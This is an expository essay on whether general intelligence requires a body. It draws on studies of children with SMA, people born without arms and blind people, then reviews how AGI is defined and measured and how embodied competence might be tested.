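Spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) is an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. As *Beyond Gross Motor Function* explains, untreated babies with type 1 never sit unaided, while children with type 2 can sit. Children with type 2 do not normally learn to walk, but they can see, hear and handle objects, so studying them comes close to isolating the effect of not moving around.

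Earlier studies had found that young children with spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) type 2 could succeed at spatial search tasks. *Early locomotion and the development of spatial language* compared how 12 French children with SMA type 2, with an average age of 33 months, and 12 healthy children understood and used spatial terms. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière report that in some studies children with SMA had rich spatial representations and good spatial language, although they had never moved around by themselves. They also urge caution, because these children's brains may not develop in the usual way. A child might reach the same skill by a different route, but even that would contradict a strict reading of Piaget, which allows no other route.

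The results for grammar are stranger. In *Toddling into language*, Sieratzki and Woll (2002) studied children with SMA aged 18 to 35 months. Their vocabulary was normal for their age, but they were markedly early in over-regularising, making mistakes such as "goed" for "went". A child who says "goed" has learned a rule and is applying it too widely, since she is unlikely to have heard the word from an adult. *Moving ahead in language* (Sieratzki and Woll, 2005) discusses another team's data on early language in children with SMA type 2 aged 36 to 47 months.

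*Motor impairment and language*, a notice on a linguistics mailing list, offers two compatible explanations. One is that walking and talking compete for a toddler's effort, so a child who cannot explore the room has more effort left for talking. The other is that the kind of learning that produces motor skills also produces the rules of word formation. If the second explanation is correct, this kind of learning can apparently work on grammar without much practice on walking, though an advocate of embodiment might still welcome the explanation because it ties language to movement.

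More recent findings about SMA are less encouraging. Shapiro's *Neurodevelopmental issues emerging as patients live longer* describes an international survey in which clinicians reported neurodevelopmental problems, including intellectual disability and delayed speech, in about 43% of children with early-onset SMA. Doctors had not usually considered such problems part of the disease, and noticed them as better treatments kept more children alive. In *Communicative development inventory in type 1 and presymptomatic infants*, Buchignani, Cicala and colleagues found that language in treated children may develop in a similar way to movement, with the children gaining skills that untreated children usually lack but not catching up with their peers. However, *Communicative Development Inventories (CDIs) in etiologically diverse developmental conditions*, a 2026 review, describes intelligence in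 type 1 as usually unaffected and cites an Italian study in which 81% of babies with type 1 had preserved comprehension at eight months.

A child with SMA who does well at language shows that language can develop without walking. The children who move least seem to have the most trouble, which could suggest that minds need bodies, but this is weaker evidence because their trouble may have other causes. Severe SMA also weakens the mouth and breathing muscles, and the genetic fault may affect the brain directly, any of which could delay speech.

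In 1962, the linguist Eric Lenneberg described an eight-year-old boy who had never been able to speak because he could not control the necessary muscles. The boy still understood spoken English, and could follow instructions and answer questions by nodding or shaking his head. This one case refutes the claim that children must produce speech in order to understand it. But the boy could hear and see, and people had been talking to him all his life.

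### Recognising actions without arms

When you watch someone turn a wrench, parts of your brain that would move your own hand become active. According to motor simulation theories, this silent imitation is how you understand what the other person is doing. Kremelberg relies on this sort of brain evidence, which can be tested against people born without arms. They have no hand movements to imitate with, so if the theories are right, they should be worse at recognising what other people's hands are doing.

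In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016), Vannuscorps and Caramazza ran eight experiments with only five people born with absent or severely shortened arms. Despite some variability, the participants could perceive, predict, understand and remember arm movements as efficiently as other people. Vannuscorps and Caramazza added three more participants in a follow-up, *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), and compared all eight with 27 people with typical limbs.

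In one task, participants watched an actress mime 20 actions, such as playing a guitar, in clips that grew longer until they could name the action. Participants born without arms and controls both typically needed a little under a second of movement, with the controls needing slightly more. In another task, the actor appeared only as 12 points of light at the joints. The seven participants with legs but without typical arms recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions, compared with 14 for the controls. They recognised leg actions as well as the controls did, with a median of 18 compared with 17. The eighth participant, who was also born without legs, did worse than the controls on both arm and leg actions. When Vannuscorps and Caramazza showed the same arm actions in ordinary video, both groups recognised more than 19 of the 20 on average.

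This made them revise their earlier view. In 2016, they had focused on two participants who did well with the points of light, and concluded that vision alone could be enough even under very poor conditions. They now think that imitation supplements vision when the picture is bad, much as lip-reading helps people follow speech in a noisy room. Bodily experience therefore seems useful for recognising actions, but not necessary when the view is clear.

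People born without arms might develop unusually good visual systems to compensate. Vannuscorps and Caramazza accept this possibility but think it unlikely, partly because some patients who lose control of movement later in life still recognise actions normally. The participants' experience with objects is a bigger limitation if the question is whether intelligence needs a body. One of them had ordinary hands attached just below the shoulders, and people without hands often learn to eat and write with their feet, so they still learn about objects by handling them.

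People can also know the limits of a movement they have never made. In *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task*, a man born without arms judged whether drawings showed a left or a right hand. Most people take longer when the hand is in an awkward position, and psychologists had assumed that this was because they imagined moving their own hand into place. The man was as fast and accurate as other people, and awkward positions slowed him down too. In *The Impact of Limited Previous Motor Experience on Action Possibility Judgments*, people with SMA predicted how long various movements would take, and their estimates rose with difficulty just as other people's did. That paper interprets the similarity as a sign that people with SMA do simulate movement, whereas the study of the man without arms uses a similar result to argue that simulation isn't needed. On either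 interpretation, people can gain this knowledge with little or no experience of making the movements.

### Knowing what things look like without sight

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that no amount of explanation could make a blind person understand colour. A blind person who learned that marigolds were yellow might think "yellow" was the name of their texture.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 people blind from birth with two groups of sighted people, 20 tested in the laboratory and 35 online. In one task, participants sorted the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The average blind and sighted groupings correlated at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. Blind and sighted participants also, on average, ranked animals in nearly the same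 order by size and height, although individual blind participants agreed less closely with the sighted order.

The disagreements suggest how the blind participants reached their answers. Half of them said a hippopotamus has fur, a sensible guess about a mammal, while nearly all the sighted participants said it has bare skin. More than half of the blind participants said sharks have scales, as fish generally do, while most sighted participants said they have skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is, rather than relying mainly on remembered descriptions. They note that colour was the easiest feature for sighted people to put into words, but the groups disagreed about it most.

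Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, reply that an easy description doesn't help if nobody gives it. They searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles and found that, for 23 of the 30 animals, the colour people mentioned most often was not the animal's usual one. People say "white elephant" because they have little reason to mention that an elephant is grey. They also point out that blind people probably learn from language which animals are mammals. Their objection is convincing about colour, but on either account language is still the main source of the knowledge.

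Later experiments tested whether people born blind understand why objects have the colours they do. According to the National Eye Institute's (2021) summary of a study by Kim and colleagues, people born blind know that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and understand why. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects included pairs with the same shape but different purposes, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. Both groups expected more colours on objects whose makers had a reason to make them colourful. One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention. Her explanation shows more understanding than Locke would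 have expected, but it doesn't show that she knows what yellow looks like.

Touch also seems to make a difference. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, a 2025 study, blind and sighted people expressed words through silent gestures. Blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too large or otherwise unsuitable to handle, but not for objects people can handle. This fits the idea that direct experience adds detail to a concept even when language can supply much of it.

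### From people to machines

Each of these people lacked some connection between body and world but had others, so their cases don't show that people could do without all of them. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and later wrote several books, learned language through touch, from a teacher who spelled words into her hand. There are no cases of people who grew up with no senses and no movement at all, and even Chalmers doubts that such a person would learn to think.

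They also all had human brains, which evolved in ancestors that could move and see. A baby may therefore begin life with some of what a machine would have to learn. Unused parts of the brain can also take on new functions. In people born blind, the region at the back of the brain that normally processes vision responds to language, and *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* suggests that this gives them extra capacity for language. A robot built without a camera gets no such compensation unless an engineer designs it in.

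Finally, they grew up among other people, who carried them, answered their questions and told them about what they could not see or reach. So what a person born blind knows depends partly on other people's sight. A language model's knowledge does too, through the text people wrote.

The human cases count against Kremelberg's claim that people need particular kinds of bodily experience, but they don't show what a machine needs. A toddler's ability to learn grammar without walking doesn't show that a machine without the toddler's brain could do the same. And even if toddlers did need to walk to learn grammar, a machine with vastly more text to learn from might not need to.

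Hauptman and colleagues also put their questions about colours to a text-only version of GPT-4 from 2023. The average correlation between one sighted person's answers and those of a sighted reference group was 0.72, and for blind people it was 0.59. GPT-4's answers correlated at about 0.5 on average with those of individuals in both groups, so text alone contained a good deal of the relevant information. Hauptman and colleagues think that people work out the answer from an object's purpose, while a model with so much text and memory may be able to rely more on stored facts. Some of GPT-4's mistakes were unlike a person's. Its estimate of the number of colours in scrapbooking tape was nearly five standard deviations above its own average, while blind people's estimate was only half a standard deviation above theirs. Its explanation for the number of colours in an instruction manual began "Most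 I've seen", although it had never seen one, so its explanations are a poor guide to how it reached its answers.

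## How is general cognitive capability measured, and does physical skill count?

Most attempts to measure general intelligence look only at what a system can do, not how it does it. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, argue for this approach. They agree with Turing that whether a machine can think is separate from what it can do, and they consider its abilities much easier to measure. This avoids the dispute about whether machines understand, but someone still has to choose the tasks, and that choice determines whether physical skills, such as mending a tap, count.

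Researchers have not agreed on a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts the definitions into families. Some require competence at a wide range of tasks. Others require the ability to learn any intellectual task that a person can learn, or list capabilities such as reasoning, memory and social understanding. The paper criticizes the first group for ignoring the resources a system used to master the tasks, the second for not specifying how the learning works, and the third for only naming capabilities.

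### Success in every possible environment

The broadest measure is a formula. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter compared definitions of intelligence, many of them by psychologists, and distilled them into the one that Ma and Narayanan quote, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned it into mathematics:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

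- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment, which can be anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. The rewards stand for goals, so a chess program might get 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle run, with a limit on the total reward that each can pay out.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, allowing for chance.
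- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- Σ is an instruction to multiply V by 2 to the power of −K(μ) for every environment and add up the results.

The multiplication gives simpler environments more weight. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs a 20-bit program has about one in a million. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains that an ordinary average won't work because there are infinitely many environments and no limit to how complex they can be.

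Nobody can compute the result, because there are infinitely many environments to try and no general procedure for finding K. To prove that a program is the shortest, you would have to rule out every shorter one, but some of those run forever, and no method can always tell which. K also depends on which reference machine runs the programs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions one option, the machine with the fewest internal states. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* suggests replacing K with something computable, possibly a measure by Leonid Levin that also accounts for a program's running time. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original measure as only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

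The formula treats the agent as whatever chooses the actions, and any limbs as part of the environment. The agent with the highest possible score, Hutter's AIXI, exists only as mathematics. Skill in a simulated kitchen counts for something, because the kitchen is one of the environments in E. But a program that simulates a kitchen in detail is presumably very long, and if it took a million bits, its weight would be 1/2^1,000,000. Legg and Hutter therefore include physical skill but give it hardly any weight. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) criticizes the scheme more broadly for giving a very high weight to the simplest problems and using this weighting in place of a real measure of difficulty.

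### Learning a skill and having one

Legg and Hutter also asked whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns quickly, but the adult can do more, partly because of experience. They thought that solving a difficult problem immediately depended on experience, while intelligence was the ability to adapt quickly. Most standard intelligence tests are "static", meaning that they measure what people can do on the day and do not directly measure how well they learn.

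*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a chosen range of tasks. The tester has to allow for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks differ from that practice. Suppose an apprentice can replace a tap cartridge after watching it done twice, and a robot can do it after ten thousand demonstrations. If they started with similar knowledge, Chollet would credit the apprentice with more intelligence, even though both now do the job equally well. He regards skill as only the output of intelligence, and thinks developers can give a system a lot of skill with enough data and built-in knowledge.

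Some researchers still judge language models by this standard. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) quotes Joscha Bach, who thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would still reason much better. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. This seems right, because a householder with a leak wants to know whether the plumber can fix it today and doesn't much care how many years the training took. Chollet's measure is more useful for predicting how a system will cope with jobs that nobody has thought of yet.

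Chollet's definition leaves the range of tasks open, so physical skill counts if the tester includes physical tasks. He also recommends that tests of general AI compare it with people and assume that both start with similar knowledge. This would be awkward for physical tasks, because a fair comparison between a robot and a toddler would have to allow for the reflexes and senses the toddler was born with.

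### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues examined nine definitions of AGI and drew up a scale with two dimensions. *Performance* is how well a system does a task compared with people. *Generality* is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. An "Emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult, and the "Expert" and "Exceptional" levels begin at the 90th and 99th percentiles. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT as Emerging AGI because it was competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple programming, but not at most.

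Morris and colleagues treat physical ability as optional, but require the ability to learn new tasks and to know when to ask for help. They point out that most definitions cover only cognitive tasks, and that AI systems' physical abilities seem to lag behind their other abilities. The lag is a weak reason to exclude physical tasks, since what counts as general shouldn't depend on which abilities engineers find hardest to build. Morris and colleagues also allow that a body may be necessary for acquiring the knowledge that some cognitive tasks need, which is a cautious version of the acquisition claim.

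In practice, physical ability can't raise a system's level on their scale. The scale has only two columns, "narrow" and "general", and the general column covers "a wide range of non-physical tasks". A system that could both repair taps and explain how they work would be in the same cell as one that could only explain them.

Other researchers include physical skill in their measures. *Physical AI* applies the same two dimensions to physical conditions. Breadth includes variation in objects, scenes, tools and bodies as well as tasks, and depth includes accuracy, reliability and coordination over long jobs. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) rates robots on five levels inspired by those for self-driving cars. A level 1 robot handles isolated tasks, and a level 4 robot copes with a broad range of tasks it has never seen. The scale also covers humanlike thinking, but only in robots, so a language model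 without a body cannot be rated on it, however well it reasons.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, the paper adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. AI systems are scored in ten domains, each worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

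| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The most striking result is that both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which means that neither could retain what it had recently learned. Hendrycks and colleagues' project page gives scores only for these two models, so 57% is the score of a model from 2025, and the best systems may score much higher now.

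Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out motor skill and touch to test the mind rather than the equipment through which it moves and senses. This is sensible, because a worn gripper would lower a robot's score without making the robot less intelligent. But they apply this distinction unevenly. Visual and auditory processing make up 20% of the score, even though touch is excluded. The speed domain includes moving a pointer, such as a virtual mouse, but not moving a hand.

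This standard also gives odd results when applied to people. Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear, could have scored at most 80%, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues could reasonably reply that they are testing what a mind does with images and sounds, not whether its eyes and ears work. But skilled movement also depends largely on the brain, so the same reply could justify a domain for physical skill.

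### What an eleventh domain would change

If we added physical skill as an eleventh domain, weighted all eleven equally, and gave GPT-5 a zero in it because it has no body, GPT-5 would have 57 points out of 110, or about 52%. A system without a body could score at most 100 out of 110, or about 91%, even with full marks in the ten cognitive domains.

Physical skill could make up any share *w* of the total, not only an equal one. The new score is then (1 − *w*) times the cognitive score plus *w* times the physical score. The table shows how the new score changes with *w* when the physical score is zero.

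| Share given to physical skill | GPT-5's score | Highest possible score without a body |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 100% |
| One eleventh | 52% | 91% |
| One quarter | 43% | 75% |
| One half | 28.5% | 50% |

Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold for AGI at 100%, so giving physical skill a weight of even 1% would rule out every system without a body. A larger weight would change such a system's score but not whether it counts as an AGI. Morris and colleagues set a less strict threshold, since a system reaches a level by performing well enough on *most* tasks. If they added physical tasks to their general column, a system without a body could still be a Competent AGI as long as those tasks were a small enough minority.

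The zero is also an assumption. GPT-5 might score above zero if someone connected it to a robot arm, but the result would partly reflect the arm and the software linking the two.

### What an average can hide

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. He imagines a system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for long-term memory storage. Its speed earns 9 points, the same as a 90% score in general knowledge would. But a slow system can still learn and reason, while one that retains nothing can't build on its experience. He thinks the system's total score hides the lack of something essential to general intelligence.

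Reynolds would give more weight to abilities that others depend on. His illustrative weights, based partly on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, include 14% for reasoning, 13% for mathematics and 6% for speed. Applied to the published results, the full set would raise GPT-5 from 57% to about 64% and GPT-4 from 27% to about 30%. But he gives long-term memory storage only 7%, less than it had before, so his weights penalise GPT-5 less for a failing he himself criticises. Changing the weights can't solve this problem, because any average lets a strength in one domain make up for a complete absence in another. A minimum score for each domain would prevent that.

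He also suggests finding out how important an ability is by weakening it and seeing which other abilities decline. Evidence from people suggests that physical skill would get a modest weight on this test. People born without arms recognise other people's actions about as well as anyone when the view is clear, and children who have never walked can have good spatial language. A machine could be different, since its other abilities may depend on its body in ways that ours don't.

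### Profiles instead of a total

Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), avoids the weighting problem by not producing a total score. It lists ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

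They propose to measure the faculties in three steps. First, a system attempts a wide variety of tasks that the developers have kept private, so that it can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent party checks the results. Next, a large sample of people, representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, attempts the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the evaluators calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty. The ten percentages form its *cognitive profile*. A system above the median in all ten has matched at least half the sample in each faculty, while a low score in any one suggests that a system will struggle with some real tasks.

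Which people a system is compared with matters, especially for physical skills. Morris and colleagues use adults who already have the relevant skill, so they would compare a robot that mends taps with plumbers. Burnell and colleagues propose a sample of ordinary adults, many of whom could not mend a tap.

The framework is about cognition, but it includes physical ability. Burnell and colleagues define generation as the ability to produce outputs such as speech, text, "motor movements" and computer actions. Their appendix lists "motor control", the ability to control a body or robotic actuators, among the abilities they expect of a generally intelligent system. Three of them, including Legg, had also worked on Levels of AGI, which made physical ability optional. This is only limited evidence of a change in view, because motor control gets a single line, while speech generation has five sub-abilities.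 Burnell and colleagues don't cover touch, smell and the perception of temperature in detail because the importance of these senses for intelligent behaviour is unclear, but they say that the senses could be very useful for cooking or manufacturing.

It is therefore uncertain how a system without a body would do. Burnell and colleagues leave open how to combine the results within a faculty, but say that aggregating them is simplest. If the results are aggregated, a system that wrote and spoke superbly could be above the human median for generation without being able to move anything, which is Reynolds's problem on a smaller scale.

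Burnell and colleagues published hypothetical example profiles but no scores for real systems. They were still working with academic researchers on the private tests. They considered existing tests inadequate, particularly for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Is there one general ability to measure?

In psychology, "general intelligence" usually refers to a pattern in test results. Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a common factor, *g*, to explain it. If AI systems have a similar factor, we can use a few tests to predict much of how a system would do on the rest, and it makes sense to measure its general ability with a single score.

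In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for a general factor in language models by treating them as if they were people taking a set of tests. He calculated the combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. For 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, this combination accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with the usual 40–60% for people.

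This doesn't show that language models have more general intelligence than people. Krakauer points out that later models tend to be better than earlier ones at everything, which is enough to make their scores rise together. He also points out that the models have learned from much of the same text, and that their developers know which benchmarks will be used to test them.

He also found that, on four benchmarks, the common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. By then, developers were training some models to reason at length before answering. He suggests that skill at long reasoning and skill at broad recall were becoming less closely correlated. But the earlier group has eight models and the later one only four, which he says are too few to confirm a second factor.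 An earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, which he cites, put the common factor at about 66%, so the true figure may never have been as high as 92%.

If the factor is weakening, a single AGI score will become less informative, and testers will have to check more abilities separately. None of Krakauer's 14 benchmarks involves a physical task, so his results can't show whether a model that improves at mathematics would also get better at mending taps.

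### Does "general" include mending a tap?

Google co-founder Sergey Brin discussed the definition of AGI at AGI House, a meeting place for AI entrepreneurs in Silicon Valley, in remarks reported in June 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Sergey Brin Sees A Path To AGI But Not Beyond It*, he thinks of AGI as AI that can improve itself, but said that people who define it as AI that can do anything a person can do are probably more correct. For that, he said, "you absolutely need to be able to understand and interact with the physical world". He considered world models, which predict the results of a system's actions, to be key. Liang (2026) covered the same event in *Google co-founder says AGI's missing piece is the physical world, not language*. That headline goes further than Brin did, because a program that improved its own code could meet his own definition of AGI without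 interacting with the physical world.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the *cognitive* abilities of humans. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* describes a test he proposed in 2026: train a system only on material from 1911 or earlier and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did. The test requires no physical skill, though almost no human could pass it.

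Older definitions are often broader. In 1997, Mark Gubrud, who first used the term, described systems usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed testing whether a machine could make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. In 2005, Nils Nilsson asked for systems that could do the tasks people are paid to do, which must include physical ones such as plumbing. OpenAI's charter defines the goal as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", so a system without a body could qualify if more than half of that work, by value, is not physical. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include robotics, because it closed its robotics division in 2021.

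At the other extreme, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language". He separates generality from level of ability, so he considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models general but barely articulate. On this view, AGI arrived years ago without a body, whereas on Nilsson's it won't arrive until a machine can do a plumber's job.

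Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object that a definition limited to cognitive tasks isn't general, because it seems to leave out physical ones such as locomotion. But they don't conclude that testers should add physical tasks, because they think people aren't general either. Evolution fitted us for survival in the physical world, so walking feels easy to us and chess feels hard, while the reverse is true for computers. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. In their view, adding physical skill as an eleventh domain to a ten-domain test based on people would therefore not make the test more general. They want to replace AGI with a goal based on how quickly a system can learn new tasks and how wide a range of important tasks it can learn.

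Hassabis and Elon Musk have said that this kind of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They are right that "general" doesn't have to mean unlimited. A general practitioner, for example, doesn't perform heart surgery. But this doesn't justify leaving out physical tasks, because using one's hands is well within the ordinary human range. A better reason to leave them out is that losing the use of one's hands doesn't make a person less intelligent. That is a good reason to exclude physical skill from a measure of intelligence, but a poor reason to ignore it when the claim is that a machine can do whatever people can.

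Reporting cognitive and physical results separately would serve both purposes. Scores of 57% for cognition and zero for physical skill are more informative than a combined 52%, because a system with slightly weaker cognition than GPT-5 and some physical skill, such as the ability to repair a tap, could also score 52%.

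## How could embodied competence be turned into a test?

Reporting physical skill separately from cognition requires a test of physical skill. Researchers have been proposing such tests for decades, but most of the proposals are only a sentence or two long. They describe a task a machine should be able to do, but leave out the rules for deciding whether it has succeeded.

### The named tests

Harnad's Total Turing Test, which requires a robot to do everything people can do, was partly a response to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined sitting in a room and answering messages in Chinese by following a program's rules for which symbols to send back. He would understand no Chinese, however good his answers were, and he concluded that a computer running the program would not understand it either. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, Harnad accepts this objection to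 tests that use only typed messages but argues that it fails against a robot that can see. To take the place of the whole robot, Searle would have to do the work of its cameras by looking at the objects himself, and he would then be seeing them. If he received only the cameras' output, he would be leaving out part of the robot.

That is a reason to prefer a robot test to a typed one, but it doesn't show that a robot that passes really sees. Harnad's *Minds, Machines and Turing* describes a hierarchy of tests, from "toy" fragments of human ability, through typed conversation and robotic ability, to a match with our inner workings. His robot test covers everything people can do because, although many mechanisms could reproduce one human skill, such as chess, he expected that fewer could reproduce them all. Nobody can list everything people do, so the test can't be finished, and any physical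 test that someone could complete in practice is a test of fragments. The robot must also act just as a person would, so a machine that mended taps perfectly by an inhuman method would probably fail.

Critics complain that Turing's test depends too much on language and is not grounded in the physical world. Cohen (2005) points out in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* that this complaint, paradoxically, leads to tests that are even harder and broader.

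Nils Nilsson's employment test, from 2005, is easier to apply in stages. It measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson's lecture slides list jobs such as meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist and computer programmer, so a system without a body could get a partial score but not a full one. One weakness is that thousands of special-purpose machines could raise the fraction even if none of them was general. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes Nilsson's call for general-purpose systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. The test therefore has to apply to one system at a time and measure what it can do rather than how many jobs have disappeared. As the computer scientist Ernest Davis points out, new technology often transforms a process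 instead of doing what people did. Dishwashers, for example, replaced a lot of washing-up by hand without having the manual skills it requires.

According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013), the coffee test began as Steve Wozniak's 2007 prediction that no robot would ever manage to enter an unfamiliar home and brew coffee there. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* treats the test as a special case of Nilsson's test that requires skill with tools. Assembly Magazine reports a later version, in which Wozniak challenged inventors to build a robot that could walk into his own house and brew a perfect cup. This version is much easier, because an inventor could measure Wozniak's kitchen and program the robot for that kitchen alone.

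A person who can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen can almost certainly make tea and wipe up a spill there too, but we can't assume this of a robot. Davis warns that tests designed for people rely on the assumption that the test-taker has the basic features of human intelligence. A robot's success at the coffee test is good evidence that it can make coffee in unfamiliar kitchens, but much weaker evidence of general physical competence than a person's success would be.

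In 2023, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed an *embodied Turing test* that compares machines with animals. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam as well as a real beaver. The test would show whether a machine could perceive, move and adapt like an animal, without requiring it to speak. This seems a sensible place to start because, as Harnad observes, many species have physical skills without language, but none is known to have language without physical skills. Passing would not show human-level intelligence, however, and a machine that matched a beaver at building dams might not match a squirrel at jumping between branches.

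The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on when the first general AI system will arrive, and one of its conditions is that the system can assemble a model car. Its question on "weakly general" AI has no physical condition, so a system without a body could satisfy it. Assembling the car would require handling small parts carefully over many steps, but one success would not show that the robot could make coffee or build the car again the next day.

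Goertzel's "robot college student test", which MIRI also describes, requires a robot to enrol at a university, attend classes as people do and earn a degree. How much physical skill this takes depends on the course. A mathematics degree might require little beyond getting to lectures, while a dentistry degree would require a great deal.

Tan and Jaiswal doubt that any single test will settle the matter. They think most discerning researchers won't accept that a system has AGI until it has successfully controlled a robot in live, uncontrolled conditions for an extended period. They may be right about what would convince people, but Adams and colleagues argue that testers must specify the agent, the task and the environment, because otherwise even a convincing demonstration is hard to repeat or compare with anything else. Testers could meet both demands by testing the robot in homes left as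 they are, with fixed rules for choosing the homes and judging the result.

### What a test has to fix

A developer who wanted a mediocre robot to pass could exploit any gaps in the rules. Looking for these gaps is a good way to work out what the rules should cover.

The most obvious way to game a coffee-making test is to train the robot to make coffee and nothing else. A test of general competence therefore needs a range of tasks, preferably ones the developer doesn't know in advance. Counting the tasks is a poor way to measure this range. As *Physical AI* points out, many tasks with different names involve the same grasp and motion, while a small change in friction may call for quite different control. Wiping a table and wiping a shelf may be practically the same task, but a robot that can open a loose jar may need a different skill to open a stiff one.

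The developer could also rehearse in the test kitchen, so the rules have to specify how new the setting must be. In *Teleopit* (2026), a study of humanoid teleoperation, a policy trained to put a bottle into a box also worked with bottles of other shapes, without extra training. This showed that the policy could handle new objects in the same task. Testers also need to know what was in the training data, because a setting that is new to them may closely resemble one the robot was trained on.

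A policy may depend on the particular machine it learned on. *Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated Experts* (2026) reports that a pipe-insertion policy succeeded 93.3% of the time on one robot arm but in only 1 of 10 trials on a second arm of the same model. The paper attributes the drop to the known sensitivity of policies to calibration, control and small differences in setup. The test's rules should therefore specify whether it covers transfer between bodies, and "the same robot" should mean the same physical machine.

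*Practice* matters because, as Chollet argued, learning a skill is different from having one. *Physical AI* calls the capacity to acquire new competence "plasticity" and measures it by the experience, time, computation, supervision and risk that the learning takes. It distinguishes three ways a robot may cope with something unfamiliar. The robot may use skills it already has, work out a solution but not retain it, or learn a new skill and keep it. In the third case, it should do better next time without having lost its old skills or its ability to learn. *Physical AI* includes this lasting improvement in its definition of physical AGI, so a test on a single day can't establish that a robot has physical AGI.

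Human help can make a robot seem more capable than it is. Help during a trial is easy to forbid, but help beforehand can have the same effect. *Physical AI* counts demonstrations, feedback and manual adjustments among the resources used to adapt to a new task. A robot that takes four hours to make coffee has arguably not passed, so the test should also have a time limit.

Reliability is hard to judge because a developer can film fifty attempts and publish only the best one. Even an honest comparison is difficult, since nobody can reset a real room exactly. *CLIFT* (2026), a study of humanoid robots doing manual tasks, deals with this by using the same starting arrangements for every system and running 100 trials per task.

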